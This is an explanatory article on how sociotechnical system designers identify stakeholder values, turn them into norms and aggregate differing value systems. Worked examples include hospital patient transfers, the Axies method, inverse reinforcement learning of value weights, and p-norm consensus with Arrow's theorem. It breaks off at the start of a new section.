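# Deriving norms from stakeholder values and evaluating outcomes against them

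## What are the parts of a sociotechnical system, and how do values and norms differ?

Deriving norms from stakeholder values is a way to design and govern systems that involve both people and software, such as a hospital ward, a road network or an online platform. Practitioners find out what the people affected care about, write rules that serve those concerns, and then judge the outcomes against them. Most of the technical work comes from research on multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how autonomous programs interact. The account of values comes from psychology, and much of the account of rules comes from logic and legal theory.

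The practical problem behind the approach is that the people affected can reject the results even when everyone obeys the rules. South Korea set a target that patients spend no more than 24 hours in an emergency department. *Impact of the 24-hour time target policy for emergency departments*, a study of a single medical centre, found that the share of patients who stayed past the limit fell. However, the median stay grew slightly longer, staff had more work, and some patients were abruptly expelled before their 24 hours were up. Patients forced out just before the limit still meet the target, though hardly any of the rule's supporters can have wanted this outcome.

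Rules can also fail by leaving something out. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) describes a hypothetical transport system of driverless cars in which a manufacturer listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. The manufacturer breaks no rule, because none covers eavesdropping, but the passengers lose some of the privacy that the system was supposed to protect.

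### People, organisations and software

A sociotechnical system consists of people and organisations, and the software agents and resources through which they interact under shared norms. Some writers use the term whenever a person uses a computer. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, reserve it for interactions through technology between parties who can each make their own decisions, and the multiagent literature mostly follows this usage.

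*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of transferring a patient from one hospital department to another. The stakeholders are the people and organisations with an interest in how the system is specified or run, including patients, doctors, nurses and the hospital. A principal is a stakeholder who also acts in the system and chooses what to do. The nurse and the doctor are principals, but the patient generally is not, even though the procedure exists for the patient's sake.

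That classification fits what some patients report. In *Evaluating step-down, intermediate care programme in Buckinghamshire, UK*, people who had moved from hospital to an intermediate care unit told interviewers that they had not known the move was coming or why it was happening. "I wasn't pre-warned or anything like that," one of them said. By the definition, a person is a principal if they have a choice to make, regardless of how much they stand to lose. The rules can therefore change who is a principal. If the hospital had to obtain the patient's consent before a transfer, the patient would have a decision to make and would become a principal.

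In this literature, an agent is software that acts on behalf of a principal. The physician's agent might send a record to the receiving department, while the nurse's agent requests a bed. Elsewhere in AI, the word covers almost any program that acts on its own, with or without a principal. Noriega and colleagues compare the arrangement to a business owner whose accountant prepares a government filing. The accountant does the work, but the owner must comply and bears the consequences. Because an agent's actions affect people besides its user, researchers distinguish the user, called the primary stakeholder, from everyone else affected, called the secondary stakeholders.

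Norms attach to roles, which are positions in the system such as owner, regulator or, in the hospital, sending nurse and receiving nurse. A principal who takes on a role also takes on its norms. When the night shift replaces the day shift, different people take on the same roles and the same duties.

The outcome is the state of the system that results from its participants' actions. In the transfer, it includes where the patient is now, what the new ward's staff know about the case, and who else has seen the record.

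### Values and value preferences

A value is an abstract standard, such as privacy or safety, by which people judge actions and states of the world. Researchers in this field who need a list of values usually start with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, in which neighbours such as power and achievement rest on similar motives and values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and the pursuit of one's own interests is opposite concern for others.

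Samples from 67 nations support this structure, though individuals differ considerably in how they rank the ten values. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed, but the analysis found no additional value. Schwartz grants that no test can settle whether the list is complete.

The lists of values in engineering papers differ somewhat from Schwartz's. Chopra and Singh give the stakeholders of their driverless cars values such as comfort, privacy, economic sustainability and speed of transportation. Neither privacy nor speed is among Schwartz's ten. His theory describes what motivates people throughout their lives, whereas a design team needs standards that a particular system can support or undermine, so someone has to translate the general values into those standards.

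People rarely get everything they value at once. A value preference is the priority a person gives one value over another in a given context, written *v*₁ ≻ *v*₂. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe Charlie, a visually impaired man who prefers safety to privacy when he travels. His agent therefore photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with his friends. When Dave, a trusted friend, travels with him, the agent doesn't need to give up any privacy.

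This seems to conflict with Schwartz's view that a person's ordered priorities are part of what characterises that person, but the two views can both hold. In a more recent restatement, Schwartz (2022) writes that values influence action when they are important to the actor and relevant in the context. Charlie may care about privacy exactly as much with Dave beside him as without, but Dave's presence changes how much the photographs would add to Charlie's safety.

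A value system is a set of values and their priorities. Some models also express it in numbers. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats a value system as something that assigns utilities to outcomes, so that a driverless car can weigh the safest route against a quicker one. Murukannaiah and colleagues, however, hold that one cannot, in general, interpret value preferences as the expected utilities of game theory. If someone ranks safety above privacy, you cannot tell from that ranking alone how much privacy an extra unit of safety is worth to them.

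### Why a value is not a norm

A norm is a rule of the system that obliges, permits, forbids, authorises or empowers someone. In the patient transfer, the nurse, the physician and the patient can all value safety and use it to rank a transfer with a full briefing above one without, but this gives nobody a duty. If the hospital adds a norm requiring the sending nurse to brief the receiving nurse before the patient leaves the ward, the sending nurse must act and the receiving nurse may expect the briefing. Once the patient has left, one can say whether the sending nurse complied. People serve a value such as safety more or less well, rather than complying with it or not.

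Social scientists distinguish values from norms in much the same way. Schwartz separates the two because norms usually concern specific actions, objects or situations, and because people rank their values by importance. Summarizing a large body of sociology and psychology, Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, similarly describe values as abstract priorities that apply across situations, and norms as expectations about conduct in a given context and role. They add a third category, moral judgements, which mark some breaches as wrong and blameworthy rather than merely improper.

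Chopra and Singh note that "values of course don't determine norms". In their driverless-car system, stakeholders concerned about safety have manufacturers install a device that disables a car after an hour's driving without a roadworthiness certificate. The owner can override the device by declaring an emergency. Other stakeholders with the same values might have chosen a fine instead, or left out the override. A single norm can also help one value and hurt another. The nurses' briefing makes the transfer safer, but if it takes place in a corridor, passers-by also hear about the patient's condition.

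People who build AI systems often blur the distinction between values and norms. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on the social side of AI alignment from the main archive of computational linguistics. When their annotators labelled what a system was meant to align with in each paper, the most frequent label was "underspecified", and many papers left the underlying normative concept unstated or confused it with the desired behaviour. In practice, a hospital that treats "safe transfer" and "briefing before departure" as the same thing cannot tell whether a transfer was unsafe because a nurse skipped the briefing or because the briefing rule does little for safety, and the two problems need different remedies.

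### What people should do and what they usually do

The word "norm" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A prescriptive norm is a rule about what someone ought to do, while a descriptive norm is a pattern in what people normally do. The distinction comes from social psychology, and Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) used it in their research on littering in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. They argued that norms substantially affect behaviour, but that researchers can see this effect only if they separate what most people approve of from what most people do, because the two sometimes influence behaviour in opposite ways.

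Chopra and Singh adapt the distinction slightly. Cialdini and colleagues were concerned with approval and disapproval, whereas a prescriptive norm in a sociotechnical system has regulatory force whether or not most participants like it. Chopra and Singh treat a descriptive norm as a summary of events over some period, so it belongs with the outcomes. For example, if the nurses leave a written note instead of giving the required briefing on busy nights, leaving a note has become the descriptive norm. The hospital can insist on the briefing, or it can decide that the note works well enough and make that the rule. Here, "norm" on its own always means a prescriptive norm.

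### Rules people can break and rules built into the machinery

A designer who wants the briefing to happen can use regulation or regimentation. Regulation states the rule but leaves participants able to break it, while regimentation builds the rule into the technology so that they cannot. Noriega and colleagues credit the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who worked on the logic of law and computer systems, and illustrate it with a bank. The bank's software can prevent an account from being overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than the account holds. The cheque is written outside the software, so a rule against doing this can only be a regulation.

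The hospital has the same boundary. Its software could block the bed's release until someone completes a briefing form, but no software can make the nurse's account of the patient accurate. Requiring the form this way might even encourage people to fill it in carelessly.

Singh has argued for years that regimentation is often not the safer choice, even where it is possible. His slides, *Autonomous Agents and Ethical Multiagent Systems*, divide the violations that regulation allows into undesirable and desirable deviations. He and Chopra give the example of a nurse who may not administer a controlled drug without a physician's prescription, but whose patient is flat-lining and could be saved by quick action. A drug cabinet that opened only with a prescription would prevent this desirable violation along with the undesirable ones. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction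 to Normative Multiagent Systems*, treat the possibility of violation as part of what a norm is. They call norms soft constraints, and their definition of a normative multiagent system requires that agents can decide whether to follow the norms.

The case for regimentation is stronger in settings such as heating control, where a system seldom needs the latitude that a nurse needs. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes placing a simulation of a building between the software agents that run it and the equipment they control, so that commands that break the rules do not execute. Ghoroghi concedes that the simulation is subject to calibration errors and drifting sensors, and that someone has to audit it and offer recourse when it wrongly blocks a command.

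Agents that run on large language models fit this scheme less neatly. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older multiagent systems, in which monitors compared behaviour with explicit rules and punished breaches, with newer ones that rely on training and on the model's reasoning about principles in ordinary language. This training makes some violations less likely but not impossible, so it is not regimentation. It is not quite regulation either, unless someone also states the rule where the other parties can see it and hold a principal to it.

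### Where the approach came from

The older of its two sources is research on norms for computer systems. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission founded by Georg Henrik von Wright, let computer scientists describe behaviour as forbidden but still possible. Ordinary specifications had excluded illegal behaviour, so they could not state what should happen after it occurred. Multiagent researchers had a related problem, which Boella and colleagues described as how to make a whole system efficient while respecting each agent's autonomy. Boella and colleagues organised a symposium on the subject in 2005 for computer scientists, logicians and social scientists.

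The other source is impatience with much of the machine ethics of the 2010s, which asked how a single machine should choose in a dilemma, typically a version of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means killing one. Chopra and Singh call this ethics in the small and dismiss surveys of people's opinions on such dilemmas as "little more than parlor games". They prefer to ask whether the system around the decision is ethical. They decline to judge Jean Valjean for stealing bread for his sister's family in *Les Misérables*, and instead fault the society that left him no decent option. They also point out that driving schools teach the mundane rules of the road, not how to resolve grand dilemmas.

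This conclusion is a little hasty, because a driverless car may still meet a case that its rules do not cover, and better rules only make such cases rarer. Murukannaiah and colleagues also criticize single-agent ethics, but they still ask both how to specify a system that reflects its stakeholders' values and how to build an agent that decides well inside it. Later work has also returned to general ethics. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (2022) sorts normative principles from moral philosophy into a taxonomy with 25 nodes, for use when stakeholders' needs conflict.

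The best argument for looking at the whole system does not depend on one's view of trolley problems. Ghoroghi observes that even if engineers make every agent in a building safe on its own, agents from different vendors, serving different people, can together cause harm that none of them chose. Testing each agent separately cannot detect this harm.

The parts connect in a loop. Stakeholders use their values to agree on norms, and principals and their agents act under those norms, sometimes breaking them. Their actions together produce an outcome. The stakeholders then compare the outcome with their values and change the norms where it falls short. Chopra and Singh divide this cycle into design, enactment and adaptation. Sometimes what the stakeholders learn changes their values too.

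## Whose values count, and how are they found out?

Before stakeholders can agree on norms, someone has to decide who the stakeholders are and find out what they value. If a hospital asks only its staff about patient transfers, the norms will serve what the staff care about, even if the hospital carries out the later steps carefully.

### Three ways to sort stakeholders

In research on multiagent systems, an agent's user is its primary stakeholder, and everyone else it affects is a secondary stakeholder. *Arnor* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an app that decides whether Alice's phone rings aloud. Alice is the primary stakeholder. Her friend Bob, who calls her during a meeting, and the coworkers sitting beside her are secondary stakeholders. If Bob has the same app on his own phone, he is the primary stakeholder of that copy.

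In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe value sensitive design as a combination of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. The approach distinguishes direct from indirect stakeholders. A University of Washington *Glossary* of terms from law, policy and design defines direct stakeholders as people who interact with the technology themselves and indirect stakeholders as people who are only affected by it.

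In business ethics, the test for who counts as a stakeholder is whether the organisation depends on them. Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, quote a 1963 memorandum from the Stanford Research Institute that defined stakeholders as the groups whose support an organisation needs in order to exist. Max Clarkson (1995) kept this test for what he called primary stakeholders, such as employees, customers and investors. His secondary stakeholders influence the organisation or are influenced by it, but it could survive without them.

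These schemes can sort the same person differently. In the patient transfer, take the sending nurse's software as the agent, the hospital's record system as the technology and the hospital as the organisation:

| Person | Multiagent research | Value sensitive design | Business ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending nurse | primary | direct | primary |
| Receiving nurse | secondary | direct | primary |
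| Patient | secondary | indirect | primary |
| Patient's daughter, whose phone number is in the record | secondary | indirect | secondary |

The patient is a secondary stakeholder of the agent because the agent works for the nurse, and an indirect stakeholder of the record system because he never uses it. But Clarkson's test makes him a primary stakeholder, because a hospital without patients would close. Small details can also change how people are classified. The Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* counts anyone who interacts with the technology's output as a direct stakeholder, so a patient who reads a printed transfer summary becomes one.

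None of these labels determines how much weight a person's values should get. In an article for *IEEE Internet Computing*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues describe a teenager who ranks privacy above safety and whose parents rank safety above privacy. The teenager's agent affects both him and his parents when it shares his location with the family. Singh likewise has each agent evaluate outcomes for its secondary stakeholders as well as its primary one.

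### Who gets left out

The 1963 definition excludes anyone whose support the organisation can do without. People who live beside a hospital and hear its ambulances all night would not count unless they could threaten its survival. According to *The Relevance of Stakeholders in an International Context*, most later studies adopted Freeman's broader 1984 definition, which covers anyone who can affect or be affected by the achievement of an organisation's objectives. This definition includes the neighbours, but it covers so many people that a design team still has to choose whom to consult.

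Arnor closes a similar gap in software engineering. It builds on Tropos, an older method that describes people by their goals, so a developer using Tropos can overlook someone who wants nothing from the system. Ajmeri and colleagues also require developers to list people who have no such goal but whom the user's plans affect, such as strangers near Alice in a theatre. In their worked example, they assume that the strangers, like Alice's coworkers, want quiet. This is a reasonable guess, but it means that developers can list someone as a stakeholder without anyone asking what that person values.

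Researchers can also leave people out when they collect data. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed agents that decide with whom to share a user's location. They tested the agents in simulated societies generated from a survey of 58 university students, 81 per cent of them men. The paper's running example involves a student's mother and uncle, whom a survey of students is poorly suited to represent.

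### Finding the values that matter in a context

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the work of finding out values into identification, estimation and aggregation. Identification finds which values are relevant in a context, estimation determines how each stakeholder ranks them, and aggregation combines the individual rankings into a collective one.

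Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, argue for using context-specific values, which apply in a particular context and are defined to suit it. A team that started from Schwartz's ten general values instead could skip the work of identifying values. On social media, for example, privacy can mean control over who collects and spreads information about you, whereas elsewhere it may mean being left alone. A municipality planning its switch to green energy could ask residents whether they care more about security or self-direction, or it could ask whether they care more about preserving the landscape or about energy independence. Liscio and colleagues expected the landscape question to be easier for residents to answer and more useful to decision-makers.

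Their method for finding such values is Axies, named after the Greek word for values. A small group of annotators reads opinions written by members of the public, one at a time, and infers the values behind each. The opinions came from two Dutch consultations in the spring of 2020, in which people chose among policy options within limits set by the government and could explain their choices in writing. A national consultation on relaxing Covid-19 measures supplied 59,461 opinions, and one on energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân supplied 3,221. Because some annotators were not fluent in Dutch, software translated the opinions into English.

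The annotators begin by working alone. Nobody can read 59,461 opinions, so a language model converts each opinion into a list of 768 numbers, which places texts with similar meanings close together. For each unread opinion *o*, the software then computes

*d*(*o*) = the smallest distance from *o* to any opinion the group has already seen or any value already on this annotator's list

and shows the annotator the opinion with the largest *d*(*o*). The annotator therefore keeps meeting opinions unlike those that came before. After each one, they can add a value, with a name and some keywords, or revise an earlier entry. One participant in the Covid-19 consultation, for example, wrote that loneliness and isolation were "a bigger killer than Corona", from which an annotator might infer the value of mental health. Annotators decide for themselves when to stop, but the advice is to continue until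 several new opinions in a row have changed nothing.

The group then merges its lists. The software presents the two most similar values first, and the annotators who proposed them explain what they meant, going back to the original opinions if necessary. The group can merge the two, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them unchanged. Once the annotators are satisfied with the list, they check it against most of the features that Schwartz attributes to values and write a defining goal for each entry. The goal for economic prosperity, for example, is "being able to pay and afford what you need".

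### How well Axies worked

Six researchers who already worked on values, four of them graduate students, used the method in two groups of three. Each group produced one list for Covid-19 and one for energy. Members worked alone for a little over an hour per context on average, and merging their results took between 105 and 120 minutes. Each list contains nine to fourteen values. These include mental health and "acceptance of misbehavior" for Covid-19, and landscape preservation and "planning for rainy days" for energy.

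Liscio and colleagues tested whether the values were specific to their context by asking two raters how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each one. They call the raters policy experts, but both were graduate students with a background in technology and policy. For Covid-19 policy, the raters scored the Covid-19 values well above the energy values and Schwartz's values, and for energy policy they scored the energy values well above the other two sets. The raters did not know which list a value came from, though a name like "energy independence" reveals its origin. Even in their own context, "control" and "equal opportunities" averaged less than 3 out of 5, and the researchers suspect that annotators had phrased them too broadly.

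Crowd workers rated the values for clarity. An earlier version of the study used 52 workers and did not compare the lists with Schwartz's. The extended version added 20 more, for a total of 72. About 81 per cent of the Axies values received an average clarity rating of at least 4 out of 5. The Covid-19 values were about as clear as Schwartz's, but the energy values were less clear than either. The least clear was "distrust", which the annotators had defined as the view that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems.

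The workers also labelled 100 opinions from each context with the values they saw in them. They used the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more on where those values applied, although agreement was low for every list. Schwartz's general values mapped unevenly onto the specific ones. In the energy context, self-direction and universalism each corresponded to several Axies values, while conformity had no counterpart in one of the two lists. A team starting from Schwartz's list would have treated several separate concerns about energy as one.

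Consistency is the weakest result. If the method is reliable, two groups working on the same opinions should arrive at similar lists. Liscio and colleagues compared the lists by measuring how far the opinions that workers had labelled with a value from one list overlapped with those labelled with a value from the other. For sets of opinions *O*₁ and *O*₂, the measure is the number of opinions in both sets divided by the number in either:

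*J* = |*O*₁ ∩ *O*₂| / |*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂|

Every value overlapped with at least one value in the other group's list for the same context, and Liscio and colleagues conclude that the lists are consistent though not identical. But two values count as overlapping (*J* > 0) if they share even one opinion. Some matches, such as "economic prosperity" and "economic security", are convincing, while others need interpretation. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that they judged consistency qualitatively and that it should be tested again with better experiments.

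The values Axies finds may not represent all stakeholders. The annotators and the two raters were all highly educated residents of the Netherlands aged between 20 and 35. The Covid-19 opinions also came from residents of the country, and Liscio and colleagues note that the resulting values may not fit healthcare providers. In their 2023 paper, they add that Axies involves stakeholders only passively, because a small group of experts decides which values the stakeholders' words express. They recommend that a representative set of stakeholders take part actively and that the list of values change over time.

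### Asking people and watching them

Once the values are listed, one can try to estimate how each person ranks them. Murukannaiah and colleagues think that asking people directly is likely to be futile. They cite research by Bostyn and colleagues in which people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas, such as trolley problems, did not predict what the same people did in real life. Murukannaiah and colleagues therefore want an agent to learn from what its user does, from whether the user approves of the agent's actions, and from whether other people reward or punish those actions.

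This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Hardly anyone has had to choose between killing one person and letting five die, so people have no experience to draw on when they answer. Most people know much more about when they are willing to let their family see where they are. Three of the same researchers worked on *Elessar*, which appeared the same year and relied on a survey in which the students chose location-sharing policies for particular contexts. Ajmeri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a few such decisions are enough to predict a person's privacy preferences accurately. Much of the objection may therefore not apply to questions about familiar, specific choices, though it still applies to questions about safety and privacy in general.

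Watching people can also mislead, because their actions reflect circumstances and habit as well as values. A nurse who leaves a written note instead of briefing her colleague may have six other patients waiting, and an observer who concludes that she values speed over safety would be mistaking a staffing shortage for a preference. A driver who has taken the same road to work for ten years may never have compared it with another, so taking it may not reflect a preference either.

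In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it. They add that people may not be aware of a preference until they have to act on it. Rules make behaviour even harder to interpret. Ajmeri and colleagues note that existing measures of compliance do not distinguish people who accept a norm as their own from people who fear the penalty.

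Observing people's behaviour also reveals their values only when they have choices to make. The patient in the transfer makes no decisions, so an agent that learns only from behaviour could learn a good deal about what the nurses value but almost nothing about what he values. Asking may be the only way to find out the values of people in his position.

### Learning a person's priorities from behaviour

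The main technique for learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the goals that would make someone's actions sensible. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses it to infer the weight a person gives to each value. The paper assumes that someone has already identified the relevant values and that everyone roughly agrees on what each one means in the setting.

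They illustrate the idea with a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability, and who gives efficiency twice the weight. Each route gets a score for efficiency from its travel time and a score for sustainability from its fuel use:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

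The driver takes the highway, which is slower but saves enough fuel to make up for the lost time. If the agent had been given only her ranking of efficiency above sustainability, it would have sent her through the city centre.

However, the weights depend on the units. Measuring fuel in units twice as large would halve the sustainability scores to −1.0 and −0.6. The same weights would then give −4.6 for the city centre and −4.8 for the highway, which would change the recommendation. This is one reason to be careful with statements such as "efficiency matters twice as much to her".

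The program learns in two stages. It starts with what each value means in practice, using pairs of action sequences, such as two trips, and a number *y* that records how much better one sequence, τ, serves the value than the other, τ′:

*y* = exp *A*(τ) / (exp *A*(τ) + exp *A*(τ′))

Here *A* is the score for that value, and a *y* of 0.5 means that both sequences serve the value equally well. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce these numbers. The program then guesses an individual's weights, predicts how someone with those weights would behave, and corrects the guess until the prediction matches the person's behaviour. Even this method needs more than observation, because experts have to provide the comparisons in the first stage by judging how well each sequence serves the value.

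Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in two settings. In one, firefighters at a high-rise fire balanced professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions). After 10,000 comparisons, the program recovered almost exactly the weights that six kinds of firefighter gave the two values. It also correctly predicted, more than 99 per cent of the time, which of two action sequences each kind would prefer.

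The other setting was a map of 714 road segments from Shanghai, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The program reproduced every simulated driver's choice of route, apart from ties, but sometimes inferred the wrong weights for the values. One kind of driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the program assigned about 0.15 to sustainability and 0.45 to efficiency. Driving on the faster roads on this map also tends to use less fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes.

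The error is harmless as long as the driver stays on those roads in the same car. If she switches to a vehicle for which the fastest road is no longer the most economical, an agent with the wrong weights may send her on slower trips to serve a value she does not hold. More data of the same kind would not help, because the program already matched her routes perfectly.

The tests were also easier than real life. The simulated agents chose according to a weighted sum of the values, as the method assumes, and had no habits or deadlines. Murukannaiah and colleagues doubt that people's value preferences generally translate into utilities of this kind. In the second stage, the program had access to each agent's complete decision rule, but in practice it would have only a limited sample of choices. Few human experts would supply thousands of precise comparisons, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues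 suggest asking people to rate sequences on a simple scale instead.

### Using choices and reasons together

Asking people for their reasons can distinguish between motives that lead to the same choice. In the Dutch consultation, the participant who wrote about loneliness wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again. Someone else could choose the same option because they think the government has no right to keep families apart. The first reason suggests concern for mental health, and the second concern for autonomy.

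Liscio and colleagues describe a method by Siebert and colleagues that estimates each person's value system from their choices and written motivations in a survey, giving priority to the values expressed in the motivations. This relies on people giving their real reasons, and Liscio and colleagues warn that some may misreport them. Motivations were also optional in the Dutch consultations, so for participants who gave none, the only evidence of their values is their choices, which are ambiguous.

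Liscio and colleagues would therefore let people correct the estimate of their values. They imagine an online discussion of Covid-19 regulations in which an agent infers the values of a participant named Amber and finds that they differ noticeably from the group's. The list of values may be missing something she cares about, or the agent may have misinterpreted what she did on the platform. The agent can show her which values it found in her arguments and ask why she voted for a particular comment. That question is easier to answer than a general one about her values because it concerns something she did, and her answer can reveal a motive that the vote alone would not. If her priorities still differ from the group's after these corrections, the disagreement is probably real, and the group has to decide what to do about it.

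## How are the values of different people combined?

A hospital ward can have only one rule about where nurses brief each other before a patient moves. If some of the people affected put privacy first and others put speed first, the rule cannot follow both rankings. A software agent that serves one person can adopt that person's priorities, but a norm binds everyone in the role it applies to. Stakeholders can either combine their value systems into one and derive the norms from it, or keep their different values and agree on a procedure for choosing norms.

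### Finding the closest compromise

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the single value system that lies closest to everyone's own. For one value, let *x*ᵢ be the weight that person *i* gives it, *w*ᵢ that person's influence and *s* the consensus. The method chooses the *s* that minimises

*U*ₚ = [Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *s*|ᵖ]¹ᐟᵖ

When there are several values, the sum covers all of them. The number *p*, which is 1 or greater, determines how much large disagreements count compared with small ones. The formula comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

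Suppose three people with equal influence give privacy weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9:

| *p* | Consensus | Distance from 0.2 | Distance from 0.3 | Distance from 0.9 | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 (median) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.47 (mean) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| ∞ | 0.55 (midpoint) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

With *p* = 1, the method minimises the total distance and picks the median, which suits the first two people. With *p* = 2, it picks the mean. As *p* grows without limit, only the largest distance matters, so the method picks the midpoint between the two extremes. Compared with the median, the midpoint is 0.25 closer to the third person and 0.25 further from each of the others.

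Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian, because it is meant to maximize total welfare, and *p* = ∞ egalitarian, because it is meant to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The first label is accurate if a person's loss is proportional to their distance from the consensus. If the loss grew with the square of the distance, the mean would maximize total welfare. Under the second label, the worst-off person is whoever is furthest from the consensus, who could be a frail patient or a hospital director with unusual opinions.

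The choice of *p* also affects how much people gain by exaggerating. If the third person claims a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.9, the median stays at 0.3, but the mean rises to 0.5 and the midpoint to 0.6, both closer to the 0.9 that person wants.

### Two tests on survey data

The 2022 paper applies the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. Each country's preference for religiosity is the share of its people who call religion important, and the remaining share is its preference for "permissiveness". This measure is crude, because people who are not religious are not necessarily permissive, but the paper uses it only as an illustration.

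When every country had equal influence, the consensus weight for religiosity was 0.504 at *p* = 1 and 0.580 at *p* = ∞. Seventeen countries had weights at or below Lithuania's 0.48 and seventeen had weights at or above Russia's 0.51, so any value between those two gives the same total distance as 0.504. The *p* = ∞ value is halfway between the lowest weight, Czechia's 0.22, and the highest, Georgia's 0.94, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

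*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) found that when countries are weighted by population, the consensus switches from permissiveness to religiosity between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. At *p* = 1, this weighting lowered the figure to 0.444, because large countries such as Germany, France and Britain lean towards permissiveness. At *p* = ∞, the figure was still 0.580, because the weights *w*ᵢ drop out of the formula in the limit. Czechia and Georgia determined this result, although together they have about 2 per cent of the total population.

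They also combined the value systems of 795 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, using estimates of how each person ranked five values. At *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature and landscape tied for first place, and leadership, cooperation and self-determination tied behind them. At every *p* they report from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness alone came first. At *p* = ∞, all five values tied. Among 795 people, someone is likely to rank each value first and someone else to rank it last, so the midpoint for every value is third place.

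A value system in this work also records which values a person thinks each policy involves, with 1 for a link between a value and a policy and 0 for no link. The most common link, between leadership and having the municipality take charge, was made by 45 per cent of participants. Since no link was made by half of the participants, *p* = 1 gave 0 for every link, while *p* = ∞ gave 0.5 for all of them. The mean, which is the share of participants who made each link, was far more informative than either.

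For the rankings, changing *p* from 1 to ∞ reduced the largest distance between a participant and the consensus from three places to two, but raised the average distance by about 8 per cent. Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with *p* before choosing *p*, because the same *p* can produce a consensus closer to the utilitarian result in one data set and closer to the egalitarian result in another.

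### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Some difficulties affect every method of combining rankings. Suppose one person ranks privacy above safety above speed, a second ranks safety above speed above privacy, and a third ranks speed above privacy above safety. Two of the three prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to speed, and two prefer speed to privacy, so majority voting produces a circle.

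The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is general. In the standard version of his theorem, a finite group of at least two people ranks at least three alternatives. Each person's ranking covers all the alternatives and is transitive, with ties allowed, and the collective ranking must have the same properties. Arrow's conditions are:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a collective ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
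- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers *a* to *b*, the collective ranking places *a* strictly above *b*.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of *a* and *b* depends only on how each person ranks *a* relative to *b*.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever the others prefer.

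No rule meets all four conditions when there are more than two values. The European example has only two, but the Dutch one has five. At *p* = 2, the method orders the Dutch values by their average position, which amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that violates independence. The collective order of two values can change when someone moves a third value up or down their ranking.

Whether Arrow's theorem applies to weights depends on what the weights mean. If a weight of 0.4 means the same amount of concern whoever reports it, a group can average its members' weights and rank the values by the result. This ranking is always transitive, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, and the order of privacy and safety depends only on the weights for those two values. Arrow's framework excludes this method because it accepts only rankings as input. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970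 that the impossibility still holds if each person's numbers measure strength of preference but can't be compared between people.

The weights in this field are not obviously comparable. They can depend on the units in which a program measures each value, as in the example of the driver choosing a route. Researchers also usually scale each person's weights to add up to 1, which makes every weight depend on what else is on the list:

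| | Privacy | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second person | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.425 |

Privacy has a higher mean weight than safety when comfort is on the list. If the design team drops comfort and rescales the remaining weights, the means become 0.48 for privacy and 0.52 for safety, although neither person has changed their mind about the two. This matters in practice because, as the tests of Axies showed, two groups of annotators can draw up different lists from the same opinions.

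### When people mean different things by a value

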